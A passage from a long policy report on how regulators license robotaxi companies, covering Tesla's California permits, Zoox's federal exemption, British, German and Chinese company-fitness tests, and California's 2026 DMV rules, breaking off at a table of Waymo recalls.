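California has approved less experienced companies as well as incumbents. Cruise had far less experience than Waymo but charged for driverless rides in San Francisco first. More recently, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Nuro secures CPUC permit to advance robo-taxi testing in California*, Nuro won a CPUC permit to carry passengers with a safety driver ahead of a planned service with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. Nuro was only partly a newcomer, since it had held California permits for delivery vehicles for years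 but had never run a robotaxi service.

Staged permits do protect the head start of earlier applicants. The CPUC's review alone took seven or eight months for Cruise and Waymo, so a latecomer with excellent software would still have to wait. But Tesla is a poor example of an unlucky latecomer, because it was logging test miles in California in 2016 and could have continued at any time.

### What the missing record has cost Tesla

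Tesla's clearest loss is California, the largest car market in the United States. More than half of Waymo's published driverless miles are there, which gives some idea of how much business Tesla is missing. Regulators had not turned Tesla down as of February, because it had never asked for permission to test without a safety driver.

There is little evidence that having no California test record hurt Tesla in other states. Neither Texas nor Florida examined Tesla's record before it started there. In Nevada, Tesla could have lost at most the 24 days between the two orders, and it probably lost no time, since it had not announced a date for its first rides.

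Tesla's fleet is also much smaller than Waymo's, at about 1,300 cars in December compared with the nearly 3,900 that Waymo recalled in June. Permits explain some of that gap, because so many of Waymo's cars are in California, but they don't explain Tesla's slow growth in Texas, where no regulator limited its fleet. Tesla kept employees in all its Austin robotaxis for about seven months, and by July 2026 it was claiming only 380,000 unsupervised miles. In October 2025 Musk said that Tesla "probably could just let it loose" in new cities but was being cautious. According to a May 2026 news report quoted in the taxi companies' filing with the Nevada Transportation Authority, he had told investors that safety validation was the limiting factor.

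Tesla's software has therefore probably held it back more than its licensing history has, but that could change as the software improves. If Tesla were ready to run without drivers everywhere, it could add cars in Dallas or Las Vegas within weeks, but in California it would still have to go through every remaining permit stage. If those reviews took as long as they did for Cruise and Waymo, a company starting in December 2026 would be unlikely to charge for a driverless ride there before late 2027.

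## Zoox: from disputed certification to federal exemption, 2022 to 2026

In July 2022 Zoox announced that it had certified a car with no steering wheel or pedals as meeting federal safety standards. The car travels in either direction and seats four passengers facing one another. Zoox did not need prior approval under self-certification, but NHTSA doubted that the car met the standards and pursued the question for almost three years.

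Zoox eventually stopped advertising that its cars complied and applied for exemptions instead. In July 2026 it received the first federal exemption for paid robotaxi service. Zoox seems to have repaired its standing by doing what its regulator wanted, but federal policy also changed during the dispute, and that probably helped at least as much.

### A car without a brake pedal

The dates below come from NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which summarizes the investigation, and from the agency's later notices.

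| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Zoox announces that its car meets all federal standards |
| September 6, 2022 | NHTSA orders Zoox to explain the basis for its certification |
| March 3, 2023 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| December 2024 | NHTSA sends Zoox an inspection report listing "multiple apparent noncompliances" |
| June 5, 2025 | Zoox requests an exemption for demonstration rides |
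| August 4, 2025 | NHTSA grants the request and closes the investigation |
| August 22, 2025 | Zoox applies for an exemption for commercial service |
| March 11, 2026 | NHTSA invites public comments |
| July 31, 2026 | The commercial exemption takes effect |

NHTSA and Zoox disagreed about how rules written for human drivers apply to a car without one. NHTSA held that the car still needed certain hand and foot controls, and visibility aids such as windshield wipers and mirrors. Zoox maintained in its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) that it had certified the cars in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards. It pointed out that NHTSA had already accepted that a car could do without a driver's seat and at least some manual controls.

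Zoox had a reasonable argument about mirrors, which serve no purpose without a driver. Its argument about brakes was weaker, because the federal standard requires a brake pedal.

### General Motors and Ford asked for permission

NHTSA called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying the car instead of seeking an exemption. Other companies had sought one, with little success. In the month of Zoox's announcement, NHTSA invited comments on exemption petitions from Ford and General Motors. GM wanted to carry passengers in the Cruise Origin, a shuttle with no driver controls, according to Automotive Dive. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022), the carmakers' trade association, urged NHTSA to grant both petitions quickly. The petitions were still pending years later, when the companies withdrew them, Carrier Management (2025) reported.

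The delivery company Nuro got an exemption in 2020 for a low-speed electric vehicle called the R2. That was an easier case because the R2 carried no passengers to protect in a crash. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described Zoox's choice to certify its own car, NHTSA had never exempted a self-driving passenger vehicle.

This comparison gives some reason to doubt that compliance wins approval. GM and Ford followed the procedure and never got a decision, while Zoox skipped it and put cars on public roads. Cruise's conduct after its October 2023 crash can't have helped GM's petition, but NHTSA had already been considering the petition for more than a year by then. Ford may have lost interest after closing Argo AI in October 2022. NHTSA accepts some of the blame, saying in its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) that its traditional approach had "proven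 inadequate" for deciding such applications promptly.

### Free rides under 28 conditions

NHTSA had for years exempted imported vehicles used for research and demonstrations from the standards. In April 2025 it opened a quicker route for vehicles built in the United States by offering them the same exemption. Zoox applied six weeks later, and NHTSA approved the request in 60 days.

Zoox conceded little in its application, saying it was applying "in order to resolve this matter" and on the understanding that its cars could stay on the road in the meantime. NHTSA then closed the investigation because Zoox had an exemption, so the inspectors' findings remained "apparent" violations. The closing summary mentions no fine, but Zoox had to remove or cover any statement that the cars met all federal standards.

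The approval letter from NHTSA (2025) set 28 conditions. Zoox could not keep any fares. It could run no more than 50 cars at a time until it had reported on a full month of driving and met with the agency. It also had to report:

- crashes and injuries within one business day, followed by video showing the entire event;
- traffic citations, and cars stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, within five business days;
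- system failures, unplanned remote assistance, hard braking and each car's mileage every month.

These duties went well beyond the Standing General Order. With the mileage reports, NHTSA could calculate Zoox's crash rate even though the public could not. The video requirement would make it harder for a company to leave out the end of a crash, as Cruise did in its first written report.

### How the exemption test works

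The demonstration exemption lasted only a year, so Zoox applied for a commercial one 18 days after receiving it. The law offers four grounds, which NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* explains. A company can argue that compliance would cause it substantial economic hardship, or that an exemption would help it develop a new safety feature or a low-emission vehicle. Zoox used the remaining ground, which is that its car is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. The process has five main steps:

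1. The company lists each requirement that its car does not meet. Zoox listed parts of eight standards, covering windshield defrosting, windshield wiping, lights, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, window glass and occupant crash protection.
2. It shows that the car is at least as safe overall, using test results and engineering analysis. It can include safety features that the standards don't require, so a strength in one area may make up for a missing part in another. It must also show that compliance would prevent it from selling the car or using it commercially.
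3. It explains why an exemption would be in the public interest.
4. NHTSA publishes the application, except for material the company wants kept confidential, and invites comments. According to NHTSA's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), the public had 30 days to respond to Zoox's application. The agency received 120 comments.
5. NHTSA decides whether the car meets the chosen ground and whether an exemption would serve both the public interest and the aims of federal safety law. It then publishes its reasons and any conditions.

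Among the commenters, the R Street Institute (2026), a think tank, supported Zoox. MEMA (2026), which represents parts suppliers, argued that the law doesn't require strict compliance when an alternative design is equally safe.

Zoox's exemptions from the two occupant protection standards may be minor. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes the agency's planned changes to the same standards as concerning sun visors and warning labels.

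Zoox may build up to 2,500 exempt cars a year for two years. The limit covers cars a company operates for paying passengers as well as cars it sells, and Zoox may not sell any to the public. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) gives the limit as 2,500 over the two years, but NHTSA's figure is annual. Zoox had only 105 cars in July 2026, so the cap won't limit production soon, but it could later because Amazon hopes to produce as many as 10,000 a year.

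### Did Zoox's record count?

Unlike the equal-safety ground, which does not require good past conduct, the hardship ground requires an applicant to have tried in good faith to comply, and this could have reopened the argument about Zoox's certification.

In the one-paragraph official summary of its decision, NHTSA (2026) gives equal overall safety as the basis for the exemption and mentions neither the certification dispute nor Zoox's recalls, though the summary leaves out much of the agency's reasoning. Past driving has a limited role in the agency's guidance. NHTSA suggests that applicants describe their test mileage, any incidents that caused death or injury, and incidents on public roads in the last five years that damaged property. It also suggests that they include a safety case and information about their safety management system. NHTSA uses this material to judge the public interest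 and set conditions, but the guidance doesn't specify how bad a record would have to be for the agency to deny an application.

Zoox's record included some safety problems. NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking after Zoox submitted two relevant crash reports (*Information Request ID PE24015-1*, 2024). In May 2025, after a crash in Las Vegas, Zoox recalled 270 vehicles because their software could misjudge a vehicle that approached slowly from the side and stopped. In July 2026 it recalled all 105 of its cars because they might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at emergencies. NHTSA approved the commercial exemption later that month. Prompt recalls may have reassured the agency that Zoox would fix its faults, but the agency has not publicly confirmed this.

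Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said the car's systems exceeded what the waived standards would have required, in an interview quoted in Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). He added that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the software drove properly. The agency therefore approved the car before it had reached a conclusion about its driving.

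NHTSA also changed a regulation that had allowed commercial exemptions only for vehicles built after the agency granted the exemption. On the day it announced Zoox's exemption, it released an amendment to cover existing vehicles, including those with demonstration exemptions, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Without the change, Zoox might have had to build a new fleet before it could charge passengers. The new exemption took effect four days before the old one expired.

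Zoox's cooperation was probably necessary, because NHTSA could hardly exempt a car whose maker insisted that it already complied. But cooperation can't have been enough by itself, since GM and Ford had gone through the exemption process from the start and received no exemption. The main difference by 2026 was that the administration was eager to approve such cars and NHTSA had a new way of supervising them.

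### Conditions that NHTSA can rewrite

NHTSA had rarely attached conditions to commercial exemptions, and when it did, they stayed the same for the life of the vehicle. That made approval difficult for a robotaxi whose software and service area kept changing, because the agency had to anticipate years of development before it could grant an exemption.

Zoox's exemption makes its cars permanently subject to "operational authorizations", which NHTSA can revise. The first sets out where and how the cars may drive. Zoox can ask for broader permission later, and NHTSA can tighten the terms if the cars cause problems. Much of the evidence for these decisions will come from Zoox's own reports.

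Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes the main conditions. Zoox must keep trained remote assistants available, stay off the road in bad weather and tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases. Its monthly reports must cover system disengagements, lane departures and citations for moving violations. If NHTSA identifies an imminent safety risk, it can order every car to stop operating. Claims Journal adds that the remote operators must be in the United States and that Zoox must publish maps of where its cars run.

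NHTSA can also end the exemption if it no longer serves the public interest or if Zoox obtained it with false or misleading information. Any interested person can petition the agency to end it. Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could charge fares.

### Pending federal rules

Zoox faces this close supervision only because its car lacks parts that federal safety standards require. Waymo's cars need no exemption, so the company can run a far larger fleet without sending NHTSA the same monthly reports.

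Zoox may not need an exemption for long. By July 2026 NHTSA had proposed changes to its standards on gear displays, defrosters, wipers, tire labels and brakes to accommodate cars without human controls, and it planned to revise others. Once NHTSA finishes these changes, Zoox could certify new cars itself, this time with the agency's agreement. NHTSA could then no longer attach special conditions to those cars unless another law or rule allowed it.

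One possible replacement is a safety case. A House committee's draft of the BUILD 250 Act, released in May 2026, would require one for automated commercial vehicles. The manufacturer would have to show that its vehicle was at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver, and describe its safety management system and how it monitors vehicles in service. But the draft amends the rules for motor carriers, such as trucking companies. Baker Donelson also wrote that summer that efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled.

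Representative Mullin's bill on first responders would regulate conduct more directly. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it would require companies to run an emergency hotline that responds within 30 seconds. During an emergency, officials could order driverless cars to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply. Companies already on the road would face civil penalties for violations, but the bill would not make good conduct a condition of entry.

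NHTSA's own proposals are at an early stage. In March 2026 it began work on performance standards for automated driving, and Morrison expects the first by the end of the Trump administration. By law, such standards must be objective, with tests that a manufacturer can use to check its vehicle. It is easier to write such a test for braking distance than for a company's candor. The agency is also updating its guidance on safety management systems, but companies can ignore it. A review program that NHTSA proposed in January 2025 would also be voluntary.

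In June 2026 the United States voted for a United Nations regulation that calls for both a safety case and a safety management system. NHTSA would have to write its own rule before American companies had to comply.

None of these proposals would make a company's past conduct a formal test for approval. A required safety management system would come closest, because officials could examine how a company trains staff, investigates crashes and corrects mistakes. For example, a regulator with that power could have asked Uber in 2017 why it had no safety division.

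## Countries that assess the company as well as the car

Bryant Walker Smith, a lawyer who specializes in automated driving, argues in *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company* (2019) that regulators should focus less on the technology and more on the company developing it. Britain and Germany have put versions of this idea into law. In China, cities issue permits in stages, and national authorities have stopped new permits for all companies after a serious failure by one.

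### Why the company matters

Smith considers the company to be the driver of a robotaxi, because the passenger does not control the car and a computer is not a legal person. States already ask whether a human driver is fit to drive, and on this view they should ask the same about the company.

He thinks the more familiar questions about trust are unproductive. Public trust in the technology changes easily, and marketing will influence it. There is no general answer to whether the public should trust the technology, because future systems do not exist yet and will differ widely.

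Stanford CIS's *How Self-Driving Car Makers Measure Their Own Progress* reports Smith's view that regulators lack the expertise, resources and time to fully understand the software. He also thought no company was likely to drive enough miles to prove statistically that its system was as good as a human driver. In a June 2019 presentation, he therefore defined safety before deployment as "reasonable confidence that the AV developer is worthy of our trust". After deployment, he would compare the car with human drivers, similar automated cars and the last automated car that failed.

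Waymo has since driven far enough to disprove part of this. Its 271 million driverless miles are plenty to compare injury crashes, though not deaths. But Smith's argument is strongest for newcomers, because a regulator deciding on a company's first driverless permit has no such mileage to look at. A large software update can also make old mileage less relevant.

The approach does not require a perfect driving record. Smith says companies can "do right even after their technologies fail", and Cruise became the standard example of a company that didn't. *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation and Trust* is more suspicious of the industry. It identifies practices that destroy trust and advises the public not to take the benefits companies promise at face value, but it accepts that companies might earn trust by behaving differently.

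### Is "trustworthy" too vague?

A company can check whether it has driven 50,000 miles, but it can't know whether an official will consider it trustworthy. Officials could use a test of trustworthiness to exclude a company they dislike for other reasons, such as its effect on taxi drivers. A candid company can also have poor software, so officials would still have to assess the car.

The test may also favor established companies, which can hire compliance staff and produce years of audited accounts. techUK, a British technology trade body, warned the government that rechecking matters already covered by United Nations vehicle rules would burden companies and make Britain lose its competitive advantage.

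I would expect the money requirements to favor incumbents more than the conduct requirements do.

Officials have more to hold against a company with a long history than against a start-up, which begins with a clean record. In 2017, for example, a test of past conduct would have been harder on Uber than on a new company with three cars. But a start-up would still have to meet any requirement for large cash reserves.

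Officials can reduce the vagueness by asking about specific conduct, such as whether a company reported its crashes fully and followed the terms of its permits. British regulators have long judged bus and truck companies this way.

### Britain's test of good repute

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets separate tests for the vehicle and the company. The vehicle must be able to drive itself "to an acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The government must also write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than matching the average driver, which is the comparison Waymo uses for its cars.

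Each authorized vehicle must have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for keeping it up to that standard. The Act says this company should be:

- "of good repute";
- "of good financial standing";
- "capable of competently discharging" the requirements placed on it.

The Act applies the same three tests to the operator that deals with problems during journeys when nobody in the car is in charge.

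The Act does not define good repute, but the term is well established in bus and truck licensing. In guidance to licensing officials, the Senior Traffic Commissioner explains it as being "trustworthy, honest, and responsible". Officials who depart from the guidance must record detailed reasons, which makes an arbitrary refusal easier to challenge.

In December 2025 the government asked for views on how to apply the tests to self-driving companies. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* suggests that evidence of good repute could include criminal convictions of the company or its senior people, character references, and disciplinary action by a regulator. Including disciplinary action is important because a test based only on convictions might have missed Cruise, which admitted a criminal charge under an agreement that deferred its prosecution.

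Financial standing means having enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life, respond to regulators and pay any penalties. The department would let small deployments meet this test more cheaply, for example with insurance or an overdraft instead of cash reserves. It also says the procedure should not limit competition, which suggests it is aware of the objection about incumbents.

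### Who can be prosecuted for a false safety report

Under the Act, a company that has or is seeking approval commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information that the rules require. Information is relevant to safety if it "would affect a reasonable observer's assessment" of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel.

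Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, but the company has a defense if it can prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The long argument over Cruise's intentions would therefore have mattered much less under this law.

| Who can be prosecuted | For what | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Giving false or misleading safety information, or withholding required information | Fine |
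| The person the company nominated as responsible for the information | The company's offense, unless that person took all reasonable precautions | 5 years in prison |
| A senior manager | Consenting to the company's offense or conniving in it | 5 years in prison |
| Anyone | Destroying, suppressing or altering required information to keep accurate information from the government | 5 years in prison |

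The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

Making one person answerable addresses a common problem in large companies, where several people review a report and each assumes that someone else has checked it. But because the offense covers information that a company volunteers, the threat of prison may lead cautious lawyers to advise volunteering less. The due diligence defense should limit that effect, but nobody will know how well until a court has applied it.

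### What Britain had approved by late 2026

The main authorization scheme was not yet running. Under the Act, the government cannot authorize any vehicle until the safety principles take effect with Parliament's approval, and the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* was still asking what they should contain. The government planned to bring the rest of the Act into force in late 2027.

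To run cars without a safety driver in Britain's pilot scheme, a company needs an order exempting them from certain vehicle rules, an official listing of the cars as self-driving and, if it carries passengers, a passenger permit, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). Officials audit the company's safety management system, review its safety case and run spot tests to check its evidence. They can therefore ask how the company finds and corrects its mistakes before its cars run without a driver. American federal regulators generally cannot require companies to go through such a check in advance.

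Applicants for the passenger permit must also show good repute, which the guidance describes in terms of "trustworthiness, compliance, and overall conduct". Under the guidance, breaking the permit's conditions may count against a company in later applications.

A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which gives British cities the kind of veto that San Diego wanted. In London that authority is Transport for London (TfL), which refused to renew Uber's ride-hailing license in 2017 because it did not consider the company "fit and proper" to hold one. A court granted Uber a shorter license in 2018, after the company changed some of its practices.

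Uber and the British developer Wayve started a paid ride service in London on September 3, 2026. The Associated Press called it the city's first self-driving taxi service in *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026), but every car had a licensed driver at the wheel. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Transport for London had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. The driver had to be ready to intervene and remained legally responsible for the car.

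The passenger permit had been available since May 15, but by early September nobody in London had completed even the first stage of getting it. Popa says the cars had drivers because of the legal route the companies chose, but the companies may have chosen it because they weren't ready to run without drivers.

A slow start probably does less harm in Britain than it would in the United States. In *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, Smith (2026) told the Senate that, as a South Carolina resident, he was ten times more likely to die in a crash than his friends in the UK. If British roads are that much safer, each mile driven by a safe robotaxi prevents fewer deaths there.

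### Germany asks whether the holder is reliable

Germany passed its law on Level 4 cars in 2021, three years before Britain's Act. The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and an authority in the relevant state approves the area where it will drive. The vehicle's holder, usually the company that runs it, must maintain it and provide a qualified technical supervisor who can remotely switch the system off or approve a maneuver.

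The German rules require those who hold or operate the vehicles to be reliable (*zuverlässig*). In German business law, a person is unreliable if their past conduct gives no assurance that they will run the business properly. Officials therefore look for facts that count against an applicant, such as relevant offenses, instead of asking for proof of good character.

Germany's *Zuverlässigkeit* ("reliability") test is closer to Britain's test than the English word suggests. European Union rules for road transport companies require "good repute" in the English version and *Zuverlässigkeit* in the German one, alongside financial standing and professional competence. Both countries extended to self-driving cars an idea they already used for trucks and buses. The British Act stands out for its detailed set of crimes for misleading the regulator about safety.

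### China's permits come in stages

Chinese developers usually get permission one city at a time. Shanghai is a typical case, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Timeline of city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025):

1. In 2018 the city issued its first plates for road tests, on 5.6 kilometers of road.
2. In 2019 it granted the first licenses for "demonstration application".
3. In 2023 it licensed companies to begin demonstration taxi operations.
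4. In July 2024 it let four companies carry passengers in driverless cars within pilot areas.
5. In July 2025 it issued its first permits for demonstration operation.

Wang and Yu (2025), in *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services*, list Pony.ai and Apollo Go among the recipients of the eight permits issued in 2025. Other permits went to taxi companies and a laboratory belonging to the carmaker SAIC. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, is the largest in China. WeRide, another large Chinese developer, runs robotaxis in cities including Beijing and Guangzhou.

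Pony.ai followed similar steps in Shenzhen, where it received a driverless testing permit before opening a driverless service. By then it had driven 25 million kilometers autonomously, but only 250,000 of them with nobody in the car, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai permitted for unmanned Robotaxi service in Shenzhen*.

Staged permits, like those in California, let officials watch a company before allowing it to do more. A difference from California's system became clear in 2026, when one company's failure in one city stopped every developer from moving up a stage.

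### Baidu's outage stops everyone's permits

On the evening of March 31, 2026, Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, the company's largest driverless service area in China. Estimates range from about 80 to more than 100 cars. Police said a system failure was the likely cause and that nobody was hurt.

A Chinese technology column, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped in place, as they were programmed to. It adds that other vehicles rear-ended some of them and that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. Neither Baidu nor the government had confirmed a detailed cause by the time cars returned to Wuhan's streets in the summer.

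| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 1 | Baidu suspends its service throughout Wuhan |
| April | National regulators halt new permits for all companies and call for a safety review |
| Late June | The industry-wide review ends |
| July | Some cities begin issuing permits again |
| Early August | Riders can order Baidu's cars in parts of Wuhan's outer districts |
| October | Xpeng, an electric carmaker, announces a permit to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou |

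The evidence for the freeze is good but unofficial. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) carried a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify it. The ministries did not respond to questions. Bloomberg's sources later described the end of the freeze in similar detail, and neither Pony.ai nor WeRide denied it in their April statements.

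Baidu's failure held back its rivals. For about three months, companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or enter new cities, but they could keep running existing services. Pony.ai said it was operating normally in four cities and that preparations for two more were going as planned. Baidu suffered more because it lost its Wuhan service for four months.

Without a published cause for the outage, outsiders can't tell whether the freeze was fair to the other companies. One outage is a reason to check every company if all their cars rely on remote servers in the same way, but if Baidu made an unusual mistake, the freeze held back its rivals over something they could not have prevented.

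A draft national standard completed in June suggests that officials saw a general problem. According to the same column, the standard requires a car's onboard system to handle a loss of communication or remote help on its own. The rule applies to the car, so a company could meet it without commenting publicly on the outage.

Safety was not the only reason for these decisions. Regulators had also frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that Baidu's robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. During the 2026 freeze, however, Shenzhen revised its rules on May 25 to clear the way for driverless taxis throughout the city, as Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) reports. One of the first permits issued after the freeze went to the developer Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi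 licenses after long freeze* (2026) interprets the resumption as a sign that competition with the United States was again a government priority.

Baidu's own return was cautious. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) found that the cars stayed out of the crowded center, and that riders in one outer district could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car. By late October, a new permit had moved Xpeng to what China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes as the last major test before commercial approval.

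### Do records cross borders?

Britain comes closest to stating in its rules that it assesses the company as well as the car. The guidance on passenger permits allows officials to consider an applicant's experience "in the UK or elsewhere", and whether a regulator has ever modified, suspended or withdrawn its permits. The Act also lets the government demand information from a company to share with a foreign regulator that asks for it, but it can't oblige foreign regulators to do the same for Britain.

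Baidu was still able to test its cars abroad after its trouble in Wuhan. It began public road tests in Switzerland in June 2026 with the bus company PostBus. In late July, while its Wuhan service was still suspended, it started testing in London with Uber and Lyft (TechNode, *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time*, 2026). Hong Kong also let it expand its trials that month (Lam, *Hong Kong ramps up autonomous vehicle tests*, 2026).

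These cases don't show that regulators considered the outage and dismissed it. In Britain, a company can test under a code of practice without first proving its good repute, as long as it keeps a safety driver in the car. The question of repute will arise if Baidu applies to carry passengers without a driver in London, where it hopes to serve the public in 2027. TfL could then ask what happened in Wuhan, and Baidu would have to decide whether to disclose information it had not made public in China.

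Pony.ai's history supports the same conclusion. It lost its California testing permits in 2021 and 2022, yet it was among the companies Shanghai approved in 2025. Chinese officials could consider years of Pony.ai's driving in their own cities, so they had little need to rely on California's decisions.

Dubai's transport authority originally chose Cruise to supply its robotaxis. GM then stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service, so Dubai did not have to judge Cruise's honesty before looking for another supplier. It signed an agreement with Pony.ai in 2025. Neither choice shows how much weight Dubai gives to a company's conduct abroad.

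Waymo may provide a clearer test, since it also plans to carry passengers in London. British officials may consider a foreign regulator's changes to a company's permits, which would include the freeway ban that California imposed on Waymo in November 2026.

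## California's 2026 rules and the freeway ban on Waymo

The California DMV adopted new rules for driverless cars on April 28, 2026, and less than seven months later the state used them to ban Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The old rules left much of the judgment about safety to the company. The new rules require more evidence before a company can deploy its cars, and they let the DMV restrict part of a service without stopping all of it.

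### What a company must submit

A company still has to certify that it has tested its cars and is satisfied that they are safe. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it must now support that claim. For an ordinary-sized driverless car, the application must include:

- certification that the car has driven 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads, throughout the operational design domain the company wants to use;
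- a description of its safety case and the evidence behind it;
- the crash reports it sent to NHTSA in the previous year;
- its hard-braking events and immobilized cars from the previous 12 months.

According to the California DMV, the 50,000-mile requirement applies to each testing phase, so a newcomer has to drive 100,000 miles in total. Whoever completes a plan or report for the application must sign it under penalty of perjury.

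The safety case must cover functional safety, safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. Functional safety concerns what happens when a part fails. Safety of the intended function concerns a system that works as designed but still does something dangerous. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the case.

The DMV must approve a complete application if the company's testing convinces the department that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The rules set no maximum crash rate and require no comparison with human drivers. A company that had many crashes in a year therefore can't tell in advance whether it will fail to meet the standard, and two officials could reach different conclusions from the same data.

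After approval, the company must report its mileage and immobilized cars every quarter, so the DMV will be able to calculate how often each company's cars get stuck per mile, which San Francisco could not do in 2023. The company must also give the DMV its full federal crash reports, and would have to continue even if NHTSA canceled its reporting order.

### Advantages for permit holders and truck developers

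A company with a deployment permit needs the DMV's approval before it adds a new area, type of road or car model, changes its hours, or raises its top speed by more than 15 mph. To apply, it has to drive 25,000 test miles, a quarter of what a newcomer needs for its first service. It can support its updated safety case with computer simulation as well as road tests. It doesn't have to compile another year of crash data, presumably because the DMV already receives its reports.

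The difference in mileage is trivial for a company with hundreds of cars, but it could cost a small start-up months.

The other advantage goes to developers of heavy trucks, who must drive 500,000 miles in each phase but can drive up to 400,000 of those in other states if they give California the same reports it requires for local testing. Robotaxi developers get no credit for miles driven elsewhere. The DMV had a practical reason to treat trucks differently, since California did not allow driverless heavy trucks until April 2026 and their developers could gain experience only in other states. But the DMV evidently thinks it can use out-of-state evidence that comes with full reports, which strengthens Tesla's complaint about local test miles.

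### When the DMV can refuse or withdraw a permit

| Action | Main grounds | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse an application (section 228.18) | A violation of the state's autonomous vehicle law or rules; an act or omission that makes the company's cars an unreasonable risk; any other finding of unreasonable risk | The company has 60 days to request a hearing |
| Suspend, revoke or restrict a permit with notice (228.24) | Incorrect or misleading information; failure to answer a DMV request; lapsed insurance; unreasonable risk; any breach of the deployment rules | 30 days' written notice |
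| Suspend, revoke or restrict a permit at once (228.24) | Misrepresentation of safety information; use of functions the company did not disclose; an open federal recall of the driving system; an imminent hazard | Immediate |
| Impose an operational restriction (228.22) | A problem that does not require full suspension | Immediate if there is an imminent hazard |

California's rules let the DMV refuse an application over any past violation of the DMV's autonomous vehicle rules, however old or minor. Nevada's officials, by contrast, decided that their law did not let them consider a newcomer's safety history. The California DMV could refuse an application over a violation in Texas only if it concluded that the company's cars posed an unreasonable risk in California.

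This is in some tension with the DMV's duty to approve a complete and satisfactory application. Because the rules do not specify which provision prevails, a company refused over an old paperwork violation could argue that the DMV had to approve its application anyway.

The DMV can act against misleading information without proving that the company intended to deceive. A company can lose its permit after 30 days' notice for filing an incorrect report. If the company misrepresented safety information, the DMV can act the same day, as it did against Cruise in 2023.

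The rules treat a company that already has a permit more leniently in one respect. The DMV "shall lift" a suspension or restriction once the company satisfies it that the problem is fixed. The rules set no minimum suspension and no heavier penalty for a second offense. This makes sense for a software fault, which engineers can correct and test. It's less clear how a company would show that it has fixed a habit of misleading officials. The DMV could still hold the old violation against the company if it later asks to expand, because the grounds for refusal also apply to those requests.

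The DMV's main new power is to restrict how a company operates. It can reduce the company's fleet, hours or area, bar it from certain types of road, or require a human in the car. The DMV can now order a company to halve its fleet, which it had to ask Cruise to do after the fire engine collision in August 2023.

A company can challenge an immediate order by requesting a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director or a department employee appointed by the director runs the hearing, which makes it a weaker check than review by an outside judge.

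### Police notices for driverless cars

California cities complained in 2022 that police could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees one break a traffic law can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, the license plate, and confirmation that the automated system was driving. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority because the car endangered people.

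The provision on notices sets no fine, but after a notice the DMV can demand video and sensor data, and a company that fails to respond risks losing its permit. The DMV can also ask a company about a credible report from the public, including one posted online.

These notices should give the DMV a record of dangerous driving that ended without a crash, which federal crash reports leave out. But an officer has to see the violation, so the number of notices will depend on where the police are as well as on how the cars drive.

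### Waymo's recalls and federal investigations

Waymo filed three recalls between December 2025 and June 2026. The details come from its own accounts in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* 25E084 (2025), 26E026 and 26E035 (both 2026).

| Recall | Cars | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars stopped or stopping for a school bus drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out | Software update, finished before Waymo filed the recall |
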